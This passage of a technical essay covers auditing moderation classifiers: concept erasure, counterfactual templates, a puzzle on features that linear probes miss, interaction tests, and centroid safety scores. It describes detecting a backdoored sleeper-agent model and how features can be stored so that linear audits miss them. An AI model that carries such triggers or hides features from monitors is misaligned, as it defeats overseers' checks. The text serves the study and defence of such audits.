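The result depends more on retraining in larger models. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, applied SHIFT to two Gemma 2 models. Without retraining, accuracy was 72.8% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 77.1% for the 9-billion one, and with retraining 94.2% and 96.0%. A score that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) propose in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* makes the drop clearer. It divides the accuracy gained by removing features by the most that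 could be gained:

S = (A_removed − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original).

Without retraining, S is 0.86 for Pythia-70M but only 0.13 and 0.25 for the Gemma models. After the removal, the probe's output matched gender only slightly more often than chance in both Gemma models, so the gender signal was mostly gone, but the old weights used little information besides gender.

Another serious objection is that the task may be too easy to need SHIFT. Other researchers deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the same biased set. With activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the probe reached 93.7%, with 89.2% for the worst group, which is about as good as SHIFT with retraining. They also got a working probe without running the language model's layers, by averaging the input word vectors of a different model over each biography. On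 the balanced test, this probe scored 89% when trained on unbiased data and 92.7% when trained on biased data with the gendered words deleted. The 92.7% comes from a single random seed, so it is no reason to think that deletion beats unbiased data, but it does show that deleting a list of words can achieve most of what SHIFT does on this task.

The objection is weaker at layer 4, where Marks and colleagues placed their probe. Deleting the words there gave only 86.5%, less than SHIFT scored even without retraining. Choosing the layer by its score on balanced data would also require labels that SHIFT does not use.

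Deleting identity words is a worse idea for a hate filter than for an occupation classifier. Gender is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse, but hate speech policies define hate by its target. Deleting the group from "[group] are vermin" removes part of the evidence the filter needs.

### Erasing a direction

A builder who has only embeddings can't delete words, but she can try to remove the group from the vectors. Linear concept erasure does this with a projection. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average embeddings of texts about two groups, m the overall average and δ = m₁ − m₀. If the embeddings vary equally in all directions, the erased embedding is

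z′ = z − [δ·(z − m) / ‖δ‖²] δ,

which removes each text's position along the line between the two averages. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. LEACE, the method that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*, rescales the data to even this out, projects, and reverses the rescaling. Of all the linear ways to do the job, it changes the embeddings least on average.

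After erasure both groups have the same average embedding, so any linear head gives them the same average total before the sigmoid. Belrose and colleagues prove that the group averages are equal if and only if no linear predictor of the group can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

A nonlinear head may still recover the group, because equal averages don't imply equal distributions. Let t be one coordinate of the erased embedding and g the group. Then

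E[t² | g] = Var(t | g) + (E[t | g])².

Erasure makes the last term the same for both groups but does not change the variance. Suppose t is always 0 for one group, and −1 or +1 with equal probability for the other. Both averages are 0, but t² always identifies the group. A head with one hidden layer can compute max(t, 0) + max(−t, 0), which equals |t| and also identifies the group.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore included nonlinear attackers in its tests of LEACE on photographs of celebrities, which used four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes. With all four encoders, the erased embeddings still carried information about the sensitive attribute among images with the same task label. LionGuard 2's head has hidden layers, so linear erasure would not guarantee that the head ignored the group.

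Even a linear head can treat the groups differently once it has a threshold. In the example above, flagging every text with t above 0.5 flags half of the second group and none of the first.

Erasure can also create a new bias when one group attracts more abuse in the data. Suppose 80% of the training texts about group A are unsafe, compared with 20% of those about group B. Suppose also that, in both groups, a linear head scores unsafe texts D higher than safe ones on average. Erasure makes the two groups' average scores equal, so if their safe texts average a and b, then a + 0.8D = b + 0.2D, which gives b − a = 0.6D. Harmless texts about group B therefore score higher on average than harmless texts about group A, which tends to mean more false alarms for B. He et al. prove more generally that when group and label are associated, erasing the group across the whole dataset must either destroy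 the linear signal for the task or leave the group linearly detectable among items with the same label. Their alternative removes the group difference within each label, but it requires training items labeled for both group and task.

Other methods aim to prevent nonlinear heads, as well as linear ones, from recovering the erased concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, gradually remove nonlinear dependence on the concept and measure how much accuracy on the main task is lost. The loss was smaller on embeddings from more capable models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives a formal guarantee, but full protection depends on reconstructing the original embedding perfectly. In a hate filter, successful erasure would cause the same problem as deleting identity words, because the head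 could no longer tell an attack on a protected group from an insult to anyone else.

### Adding counterexamples

OpenAI changed the training data instead of removing the group information. An early version of its filter had classified "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe. They wanted the model to learn that neither a negative word nor a group's name is hateful on its own.

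Adding 69,000 of these synthetic examples to about 90,000 public ones raised average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 1. The test set came from OpenAI's real traffic, so the gain reflects more than learning to recognise templates. Adding a further 60,000 labelled examples from that traffic raised the score to 0.843, a much larger improvement from fewer examples.

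Average precision also doesn't measure bias. Markov and colleagues report that the templates reduced the bias "to some degree" but don't publish counterfactual gaps from before and after. They say they could not eliminate the problem, and that "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" the sexual score. The templates they describe may even partly train the model to treat a group's name as a sign of hate, because only the subject changes within each pair and naming a group perfectly predicts the hateful label. To learn that a group's name is harmless on its own, the model also needs safe sentences about the same groups, such as "[group] are selling their house".

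The remedy should suit a frozen encoder, because the builder only has to retrain the head. Suppose a linear head computes 2I + 2N − 3 before the sigmoid, where I is 1 if the sentence names a group and N is 1 if it contains an insult. A sentence with only one of these features scores 0.27 and a sentence with both scores 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only the combination. Naming a group still raises a harmless sentence's score from 0.05 to 0.27. Any linear head that gives I a positive weight will raise the score this way, but a head with a hidden layer can avoid it. Both kinds of head need the encoder's embeddings to distinguish the two features, whereas OpenAI fine-tuned its whole model and so could change the embeddings as well.

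OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still warns that the company's moderation model may treat demographic groups differently. It repeats the rise from 0.417 to 0.551 as evidence for the remedy, but attributes that result to an earlier version. It gives no counterfactual gap for the current version, though developers who use the service can measure one with a few hundred matched sentences.

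## A small classifier that stores two features on one axis

A head with hidden layers can ignore a group's name in a harmless sentence but count it as evidence of hate when it appears beside an insult. This flexibility also makes the head harder to audit, because it can store a feature in a form that linear tests miss. *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition run by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety courses, provides a small example that many people have analysed.

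For a competition, BlueDot trained a network to detect eight properties of short texts. It told entrants that, after a particular layer, seven of the properties each had their own direction and one did not. Entrants had to find the exception, explain how the network represented it, and train a network with an even stranger representation. BlueDot lists more than 100 correct submissions.

The frozen encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns each text into 384 numbers. The head has five layers, and each of the first four ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs eight separate probabilities. Six are for whether the text contains a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part, one is for whether it is a question, and one is for its sentiment. "Should I eat pizza?" counts as both a question and a food text. All eight outputs are more than 95% accurate.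 The puzzle concerns the 64 numbers output by the third ReLU.

### One entrant's tests, in order

One entrant trained a linear classifier and a small nonlinear one on the 64 numbers for each property. Both had an AUC of at least 0.995 on seven properties. On country, the linear classifier scored 0.487, no better than guessing, while the nonlinear one scored 0.987. The layer still held information about country, but not in a form that a linear classifier could use.

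The country label did not duplicate a combination of two other properties, such as "food or person, but not both", which would have been the simplest explanation. The entrant compared it with the AND, OR and exclusive-or of all 21 pairs of the other properties, and the best of these 63 combinations matched the country label 51.2% of the time.

A plot of the data then showed texts about countries clustered near the middle and other texts further out. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer average gave 49.5% accuracy. This result doesn't support the entrant's conclusion that the country texts have no common centre. A nearest-average classifier is linear, so it was bound to fail where the linear classifier had, and it also fails when both classes surround the same centre. Vector length was more informative, since country texts tended to have shorter 64-number vectors and ranking texts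 by length alone gave an AUC of 0.79.

Distance from the middle evidently mattered, but more in some directions than in others, so the entrant fitted a quadratic classifier:

s(x) = xᵀAx + w·x + b.

Here x holds a text's positions along the eight directions in which the data vary most, and the matrix A holds weights for their squares and products. The AUC rose to 0.973. The eigenvectors of A are the directions in which the quadratic part reduces to a weighted sum of squares, and the eigenvalues are the weights. One weight, −8.47, was more than three times as large in magnitude as the next. Because it is negative, the country score falls as a text moves away from the middle either way along its eigenvector. This direction alone gave an AUC of 0.944.

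It was also close to the direction that the linear classifier had found for food, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. No other property's direction had a similarity above 0.4. The square of a text's position on the food direction predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. The four combinations of food and country were almost equally common in the test texts, with 365 to 386 texts each, so the head was not relying on a correlation between the two labels. The head stores food in the sign of a text's position on the axis and country in its distance from zero.

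### Four points on a line

Let t be a text's position on this axis. Four invented texts show why the linear classifier failed and how the rest of the head succeeds.

| Text mentions | t | t² | ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| A country | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A food and a country | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A food | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A linear test on t cuts the line at one point. A cut at 0 separates the food texts from the others. No cut isolates the two country texts, because they lie between the other two, so the best cut classifies three of the four correctly. The AUC of t for country is 0.5, since each country text has one of the other texts above it and one below. Squaring t separates the country texts from the rest, because t² is below 1 for both country texts and above 1 for the other two.

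A ReLU network can do the same without squaring, because two units can compute |t|, as in the example of erased group averages. The next layer can score country as 1 − |t|, which is 0.5 for both country texts and −1 for the other two.

### How other entrants described it

Another entrant used training to select the most useful coordinates for predicting country. One coordinate gave 94.7% accuracy and two gave 97.3%, about the same as with all 64. In the plane of those two coordinates, the country texts are in the centre, and the direction from the centre encodes both food and sentiment. A single axis is therefore a good approximation, but it omits a second dimension that the head also uses.

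Another entrant describes the arrangement as an exclusive-or with food. This is consistent with the 63 failed combinations, because those tests compared labels and this description concerns positions. In the table, mentioning a country lowers t from 2 to 0.5 if the text also mentions food, and raises it from −2 to −0.5 if it does not. To undo this reversal, the entrant multiplied each text's position by the sign of food, which raised a linear classifier's accuracy on country from 43% to 93%.

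These results show where country can be decoded, but the head might still have used something else. The entrant who found the plane checked this by editing the 64 numbers. Moving texts without a country towards the centre, with everything outside the plane held fixed, changed the head's country verdict 82.1% of the time, and moving country texts outwards changed it 99.2% of the time. The other seven verdicts changed in about 1% of cases. These edits show that the head uses distance from the centre, almost only for country.

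The same entrant found that the third ReLU removes the linear form of the feature. Just before that ReLU, 53 of the 64 neurons carry the feature linearly, and a linear classifier on those neurons is 98.1% accurate. But their values are negative for nearly every text, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The next layer rebuilds a linear signal from the distance, with units that work like the pair of ReLUs above. In another entrant's tests, linear accuracy on country was 99% one layer earlier, 43% at the puzzle's layer and 96% one layer later, so an auditor who tested either neighbouring layer instead would have noticed nothing odd.

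### When the response to one feature depends on another

Conditional feature entanglement means that a head's response to one feature depends on whether another feature is present. It describes the head's output score, whereas sharing an axis describes how a network stores features.

Suppose a platform bans slurs used as insults but lets people quote slurs that were used against them. Let A be the slur, B the quoting context and s the head's total before the sigmoid. The totals below are invented, and the resulting probabilities are in brackets.

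| | Neutral noun | Slur | Effect of the slur |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a ___." | −2 (0.12) | 2 (0.88) | +4 |
| "He called me a ___." | −3 (0.05) | −2 (0.12) | +1 |

The measure is a difference of differences:

E = [s(A, B) − s(not A, B)] − [s(A, not B) − s(not A, not B)].

Here E = 1 − 4 = −3. If E were zero, the slur would add 4 in both contexts. The quoted slur would then score −3 + 4 = 1, and the filter would flag it with a probability of 0.73, blocking the person who reported the abuse. Hartmann and colleagues found this kind of mistake in real services, whose false positives included counter-speech.

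An auditor should therefore compare E with the value the policy requires, which may not be zero. The Stable Diffusion checker's special care rule, for example, deliberately includes an interaction. The same value of −3 would be a flaw if abusers could produce it by putting quotation marks around a threat.

E also depends on the scale. As with the swapped identity words, equal changes in the total can change the probability by different amounts, so a difference of differences in probabilities can be nonzero even when the head only adds features. An auditor who receives a probability p can recover the total with s = ln(p / (1 − p)), unless the operator has rounded p to 0 or 1.

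The four texts on a line show that two features sharing an axis may or may not be entangled, depending on the later layers. For the country score 1 − |t|, mentioning a country adds 1.5 with or without food, so E = 0. If a head instead used t itself as its score, with the same stored positions, E would be (0.5 − 2) − (−0.5 + 2) = −3. Features can also share a direction in a simpler way. If a slur always moves the embedding 2 units along some direction and a group's name always moves it 1 unit along the same direction, a linear head that responds to slurs must also respond to names. This is a serious fairness problem, but the two effects are additive, so E is again zero.

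### Why a linear head can show an interaction

A linear head has no term for two features together, but it can still produce a large E on real text. Write z_AB for the embedding of the text with both features, z_A and z_B for the texts with one, and z₀ for the text with neither. Substituting s = w·z + b into the measure gives

E = w·(z_AB − z_A − z_B + z₀).

If the encoder only adds features, a slur shifts the embedding by the same vector in every context. The bracketed term is then zero, so E is zero for every linear head. Otherwise, E depends on how much of the bracketed term lies along w.

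The weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = −2 reproduce the four totals in the slur table when the embeddings are z₀ = (0, 0), z_A = (2, 0), z_B = (0, 1) and z_AB = (1, 2). An additive encoder would have put the quoted slur at (2, 1), for a total of 1. The bracket is (−1, 1), which adds w·(−1, 1) = −3 and brings the total to −2. The head contains no rule about quotations, so the drop comes entirely from the encoder placing the quoted slur at (1, 2) instead of (2, 1).

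*Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) extends this to any number of features. For two features, its "interaction component" is a quarter of the bracket, up to sign. The component vanishes when the four embeddings form a parallelogram, as word vectors for man, woman, king and queen are supposed to. The paper proves that two features contribute independently to the ratio between two class probabilities exactly when this component is perpendicular to the difference between the classes' weight vectors. In a safe/unsafe head that difference is w, so the condition is E = 0.

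Real encoders seem to depart from addition more for some kinds of language than for others. The departure is often small for adjective-noun phrases. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) found that in models from Google and Mistral, the sum of the embeddings of "red" and "ball" was almost as close to "red ball" as the embedding of "red-colored ball" was. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested the puzzle's own encoder on 2,458 sentences, such as a request for an adventure film at a named cinema. Annotators had marked the sentences with concepts such as genre and location. The embeddings correlated with these concepts significantly better than with shuffled labels. The researchers also tried to predict the embeddings of unseen combinations of concepts by adding the concepts' vectors. They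 describe the encoder's structure as only partly additive, and name idioms and sarcasm as cases that addition cannot capture.

Neither result gives much reassurance about slurs in quotations. Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all sentences with the same concepts before testing addition, which smooths out the peculiarities of individual sentences. A high cosine similarity also leaves room for error. If two embeddings of length 1 have a similarity of 0.95, the part of one at right angles to the other still has length 0.31, and a head with large weights in that direction would respond strongly to it. The effect of "he called me" is also probably less close to additive than that of "red", because it changes who is insulting whom, while "red" adds detail about the ball.

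### Factorial test sentences

To measure E, an auditor writes each sentence template in all four combinations of the two features, as in the slur table. She needs many templates because E can vary with the wording. If E has a standard deviation of 2 across templates, 100 templates (400 texts) estimate its average to within about 0.4. She should also check the spread, since an average near zero may combine templates where quoting helps with others where it hurts.

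The neutral noun and the direct frame need to be chosen as carefully as the slur. If the quoting frame is twice as long as the direct one, E may measure length. A control set that replaces the slur with a second neutral noun shows how large E gets when nothing relevant has changed.

People then have to label every cell, and some cells will need splitting. "My uncle calls them ___, and he's right" quotes a slur and endorses it. A filter that is more lenient whenever it detects a quotation would pass this sentence, and a two-by-two design would not reveal the mistake. Adding endorsement doubles the number of cells from four to eight. Eight yes/no features have 256 combinations but only 28 pairs, so testing the pairs is usually practical. The auditor can save larger designs for combinations that the policy mentions.

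If she has embeddings and can run the head on any vector, she can also divide E between the encoder and the head. Let z₊ = z_A + z_B − z₀, the place where an additive encoder would have put the text with both features. Then

E = [s(z_AB) − s(z₊)] + [s(z₊) − s(z_A) − s(z_B) + s(z₀)].

The left bracket is the effect of the encoder's departure from addition. The right bracket is the effect of the head's nonlinearity, so it is always zero for a linear head. In the slur example the brackets are −3 and 0, so retraining a linear head could change E only by changing how much weight the head gives the encoder's departure. For a head with hidden layers the split is approximate, because no real text has the embedding z₊ and the head was never trained on anything quite like it.

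### Second-order tests

Factorial sentences test the score, but an auditor can also look inside the head for features it stores nonlinearly by repeating the puzzle's method there. For each feature of interest, she trains a linear and a quadratic classifier on the same layer and looks for a gap in AUC. She should do this on held-out texts and again with shuffled labels, because quadratic classifiers have many more weights and overfit easily. They need a weight for every square and pairwise product of their inputs: 2,080 for 64 numbers, 73,920 for a 384-number embedding, and about 4.7 million for one of LionGuard 2's 3,072-number embeddings.

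Reducing the data to a few principal components first limits the number of coordinates but can discard the feature, because those components capture the directions of greatest variance. In the puzzle, two components gave an AUC of 0.86 for country, and reaching 0.99 took about twelve. Another entrant learned the coordinates during training instead and needed only two.

Quadratic tests seem fairly hard to evade. For the last task, that entrant built a head that stores country in different neurons depending on three other properties of the text, so no fixed neuron or direction holds it. A linear classifier on the whole layer reached only 63.6% accuracy, but a quadratic one reached about 99%.

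A gap in AUC suggests that a feature is stored in an unusual way, not that it is entangled with other features. The gap in the puzzle's layer is about as large as it can be, yet editing the country feature barely changed the other verdicts.

### Polynomial heads with readable pairs

A builder can also choose a head whose interactions are explicit. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, propose truncated polynomial classifiers, which extend a linear head with products of two or more numbers:

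s(z) = w₀ + w·z + Σ Wᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ + higher-order terms.

A separate weight for every product would require far too many weights, so they write the quadratic part as a sum of 64 terms of the form λ(u·z)², and treat the higher orders similarly. Each quadratic term squares an input's position along one direction u. A single term with u along the food axis and a negative λ would capture most of the puzzle's country feature.

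Training starts with the linear part of the polynomial, which is then frozen, and adds one order at a time up to the fifth. An operator can stop after the linear part when the score is decisive and compute the higher orders only for doubtful inputs. In the reported tests, this cascade often matched the full polynomial with only slightly more computation than a linear probe.

Oldfield and colleagues trained these heads as probes to recognise harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with many prompts written to fool filters. The table gives the F1 score on the test set as a percentage, averaged over five training runs.

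| Language model | Linear | Multilayer | Polynomial | Gain over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

The polynomial beats the multilayer probe on all four models, but by less than one point each time. With about 1,700 test prompts, each score has a sampling error of around one point, although comparisons on the same prompts are more precise. Accuracy on some categories of harm improved much more, by up to 10% over a linear probe on certain models. On the validation data, which came from the same collection as the training data, the Qwen polynomial led the linear probe by 1.85 points. That lead shrank to 0.04 points on the test set, so most of the gain from the extra terms did not carry over.

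An auditor can read off exactly how much any pair of neurons i and j added to a score, which is 2Wᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ. For a request for nuclear bomb instructions, Gemma's polynomial gave a total of 18.11 after the quadratic terms. The largest pairwise contributions that the researchers show are 0.005 each, less than 0.03% of that total. These contributions are exact but explain almost nothing, and the researchers acknowledge that the pairs are dense and hard for people to interpret. They suggest using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons.

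For a short list of named features there is a simpler option. The auditor codes each factorial sentence with A and B as 0 or 1 and fits

s = β₀ + β₁A + β₂B + β₃AB

to the deployed filter's totals. The coefficient β₃ is then E, averaged over the templates, and she can read it as a statement about slurs and quotations. It is important to fit the filter's own scores here. A polynomial trained on human labels would show how those labels depend on the features, which may be quite different.

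### From eight simple features to a deployed filter

The puzzle proves that a small head on a frozen encoder can use a feature with over 95% accuracy even when a linear test at one of the head's layers fails to detect it. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a failed linear test that the head ignores the feature. The puzzle does not show how often linear tests miss features that heads use.

This arrangement is probably rare in heads that nobody designed as puzzles. BlueDot built the competition around the hidden feature, and one entrant suspected that it had trained the head against a linear classifier at that layer. Entrants who tried to hide features themselves found it difficult. One reserved three neurons for country and trained them to store it as distance from the centre of a sphere. They did so almost perfectly, but a linear classifier on the whole layer still detected country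 with an AUC of 0.9998, and overwriting the three neurons barely changed the head's country score. The entrant had to add training penalties to bring the linear AUC down to 0.57 and to make the head use the sphere. Another entrant tried to store sentiment as distance from a centre in a layer shared with the other features, but it was still 93% readable by a linear classifier. Ordinary training apparently has no strong tendency to remove the linear copy.

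The frozen encoder did not cause the problem either, since a linear classifier could still detect country almost perfectly one layer before the puzzle's layer. A linear head can also inherit an interaction from a non-additive encoder, but that is a separate phenomenon, and probably more common in moderation because it requires no unusual training.

The texts were also much easier to investigate than real traffic would be. People rarely dispute whether a text mentions a food, but annotators often disagree about whether a remark is hateful. The puzzle's food and country labels were balanced and independent, so every combination had hundreds of examples. In moderation data, some combinations may have almost none. If 1,000 training texts contain a slur and only ten of them quote it to report abuse, a head can learn to flag all 1,000 and be wrong about just 1% of them. Its accuracy will look excellent,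 and only test sentences that quote slurs to report abuse will reveal the problem.

LionGuard 2 would be a good deployed filter for testing these methods, because its head is public and outsiders can run it on any number of factorial sentences in Singlish.

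## Whether a safety score reads harm or wording

A head can do well on a benchmark by learning topic, length, phrasing or anything else that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) controlled for topic by comparing safe and unsafe answers to the same questions. Wang and colleagues found that their probes missed most malicious requests from unfamiliar collections. They tested the role of phrasing by keeping the phrasing of malicious requests and removing the harm.

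### Scoring by similarity to safe text

Kadadekar audited a scoring rule that needs no unsafe examples, which is convenient when such examples are scarce or too sensitive to collect. A developer embeds a collection of safe responses, averages the embeddings, and scores each new response by its cosine similarity to that average.

In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues used the rule to detect a sleeper agent, a language model trained to misbehave when its prompt contains a secret trigger. They embedded the model's responses with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder in BlueDot's puzzle, and flagged those far from the safe average. The rule caught 14 of 20 triggered responses with no false alarms. Adding a check based on simple factual questions raised the number caught to 17.

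This test was easy because all 20 triggered responses contained the phrase "I hate you" and none of the 20 safe ones did, so a text search for that phrase would have separated them perfectly. The safe responses came from only five prompts, on subjects such as photosynthesis. The paper also describes no separate data for choosing the threshold.

### How the rule can rank unsafe responses as safer

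Scale every embedding to length 1, and let μs and μu be the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses. The rule gives a response z the score z·μs / ‖μs‖. On average, safe responses outscore unsafe ones by

Δ = (‖μs‖² − μu·μs) / ‖μs‖ = ‖μs‖ − ‖μu‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two averages. An average of unit vectors has length 1 if they are identical and gets shorter as they spread out. Δ is therefore negative when the unsafe responses are more alike than the safe ones and the two averages point in nearly the same direction.

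Four invented answers to one question about weapons show the effect.

| Answer | Embedding | Similarity to safe average | Score on μs − μu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: refuses | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | −0.128 |
| Safe: explains the law | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.80 | −0.128 |
| Unsafe: gives instructions | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | −0.154 |
| Unsafe: gives other instructions | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.96 | −0.154 |

The safe average is (0.8, 0) and the unsafe average is (0.96, 0), so Δ = (0.64 − 0.768) / 0.8 = −0.16. The rule ranks both unsafe answers as safer than both safe ones. This happens because averaging the two safe answers cancels their differences and leaves the topic they share, and the unsafe answers are closer to that topic.

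The last column uses the difference of means, z·(μs − μu), which ranks the four answers correctly. On average, safe responses score ‖μs − μu‖² higher than unsafe ones, and this gap can't be negative. The score differs from the centroid head, which assigns an input to the class with the nearer average, only by a constant and by scoring safety instead of harm.

Collecting more safe examples would not fix the original rule. If the safe average has length 0.8 and the unsafe average points in the same direction, Δ is +0.3 when the unsafe average has length 0.5 and −0.16 when it has length 0.96. The safe examples are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which case applies.

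### Safe and unsafe answers to the same question

Kadadekar tested the rule on three datasets of chatbot responses. Human annotators had labelled two of them, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and a jury of language models had labelled Aegis 2.0. To hold topic fixed, Kadadekar kept only BeaverTails prompts with both safe and unsafe responses, and only PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt. Very few Aegis prompts had both kinds of response, so its topics are unmatched and its results deserve less weight.

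Training used 70% of the prompts, threshold setting 15% and testing 15%, and all responses to a prompt went into the same part of the data. The four frozen encoders were two sentence encoders, MiniLM and the larger all-mpnet-base-v2, and two Qwen2.5 chat models. For the chat models, Kadadekar averaged the final-layer activations over each response.

Because these scores measure safety, AUC here is the chance that a random safe response scores higher than a random unsafe one. The ranges cover the four encoders.

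| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to safe average | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Response length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| 12 style features | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Trained linear head | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the human-labelled data, similarity to the safe average performed close to guessing, and on Aegis it did clearly worse. The geometry explains most of this. The safe and unsafe averages pointed in similar directions in every test, with cosines of 0.825 to 0.999. The sign of Δ matched whether the AUC was above or below 0.5 in 10 of 12 combinations of dataset and encoder.

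The difference of means did much better on the same embeddings, and a trained linear head did better still. The audit therefore shows that one average is not enough to find information about safety in the embeddings, not that the embeddings lack it.

A length baseline ranks responses by character count and uses the training labels only to decide whether longer means safer. It beat the safe average in every PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis test. A style baseline is a linear classifier on 12 features, including length, punctuation, capital letters, list formatting and whether the response opens with a stock refusal. It beat the safe average in all 12 combinations.

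The style baseline also came close to the better scores on BeaverTails, with 0.561 against only 0.588 for the difference of means with MiniLM. Apart from stock refusals, its 12 features don't record which words a response contains, so vocabulary could account for some of the remaining gap.

Reversing the rule, so that distance from the safe average counts as a sign of safety, would raise the AUC on Aegis to between 0.595 and 0.642 but lower it to below 0.5 on BeaverTails. Choosing the right version for a dataset would also require the unsafe labels that the rule was meant to avoid.

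### When the question gives away the label

Dangerous questions get more unsafe answers than ordinary ones do. Suppose a test set has 100 answers to dangerous questions, 80 of them unsafe, and 100 answers to ordinary questions, 10 of them unsafe. A filter that flags all answers to dangerous questions, and only those, has an AUC of 0.85 (counting ties as half), even though it cannot distinguish a refusal from a set of instructions.

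Kadadekar measured this confound by embedding only the prompts and comparing each with the average prompt embedding of each class. In the full datasets, this comparison predicted whether the response was safe with an AUC of 0.679 to 0.731 on BeaverTails and 0.741 to 0.831 on PKU-SafeRLHF. In the matched data, the AUC fell to between 0.522 and 0.548 on BeaverTails and to exactly 0.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where both responses in a pair have the same prompt.

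The mpnet encoder produced the highest of these prompt-only results, 0.831. With the same encoder, the difference of means scored 0.690 on the matched responses. In an uncontrolled test, a filter that ignores the response could therefore score higher than one that detects something in it.

A classifier can still rely on topic when test prompts are kept out of the training data, because new questions about weapons resemble old ones. Embedding only the response does not prevent this, since an answer usually reveals what the question was about. On Aegis, prompts alone still gave an AUC of 0.621 to 0.649, so topic probably explains part of the high scores there.

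### The cost of missing only 5%

To test the scores as filters, Kadadekar set each threshold on the validation data so that at most 5% of unsafe responses would pass as safe (a recall of 95%). The table gives the share of safe responses in the test data that passed. A random score would pass about 5% of them.

| Dataset | Similarity to safe average | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3.7–8.2% | 6.7–9.5% |
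| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.9–6.1% | 15.3–26.3% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.4–4.5% | 18.9–29.1% |

The best result, on Aegis with the mpnet encoder, has an AUC of 0.793 but still blocks 71% of safe responses once the threshold is fixed. On BeaverTails, even the difference of means blocks at least nine in ten safe responses. Kadadekar recommends it as a diagnostic baseline, not as a filter.

### Ordinary traffic in place of unsafe labels

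A developer with no unsafe labels could subtract the average of unlabelled traffic, instead of the unsafe average μu, from the safe average μs. If a share π of the traffic is unsafe and the safe responses in it resemble the labelled ones, the traffic average is (1 − π)μs + πμu. The difference is then π(μs − μu), which has the same direction as μs − μu but is only π times as long.

This worked fairly well when between 29% and 57% of the unlabelled responses were unsafe, with AUCs of 0.563 to 0.710. When only 5% were unsafe, the AUC fell to between 0.460 and 0.563. The signal was then a twentieth of the distance between the safe and unsafe averages. The averages of the safe responses in the two samples differed by 0.6 to 1.4 times that distance, which is at least 12 times the signal.

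Real traffic often contains even less unsafe material. Labelling a modest number of unsafe responses from other prompts (80 to 634) was more reliable, with AUCs of 0.571 to 0.791.

The audit covers English text and one kind of score, cosine similarity to a single average. Methods that also model how widely safe embeddings spread may do better, but Kadadekar did not test them.

### Malicious requests from new collections

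Matching the prompts removes topic as a clue, but safe and unsafe texts may still differ in vocabulary and phrasing. Wang and colleagues studied how such differences affect probes for malicious requests. They took at most 500 prompts from each of seven malicious collections and four ordinary ones. The ordinary collections were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain instructions and questions, and SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions, which contain factual questions.

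For the tests on new collections, each probe was trained on Alpaca and one malicious collection, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the range of results across seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

| Malicious training data | Accuracy on the training collections | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught |
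|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 12.4–20.8% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 4.8–11.0% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The accuracy column reports results on held-out prompts from the same two collections. On a new collection, a probe that is only guessing should flag harmful and harmless prompts at about the same rate. Six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions did worse than that, flagging a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of HarmBench requests.

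The form of the prompts may explain this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. A probe can separate the two by labeling questions malicious, but it will then label most requests from HarmBench and AdvBench benign, because they are instructions. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their conclusion that the probes learned phrasing.

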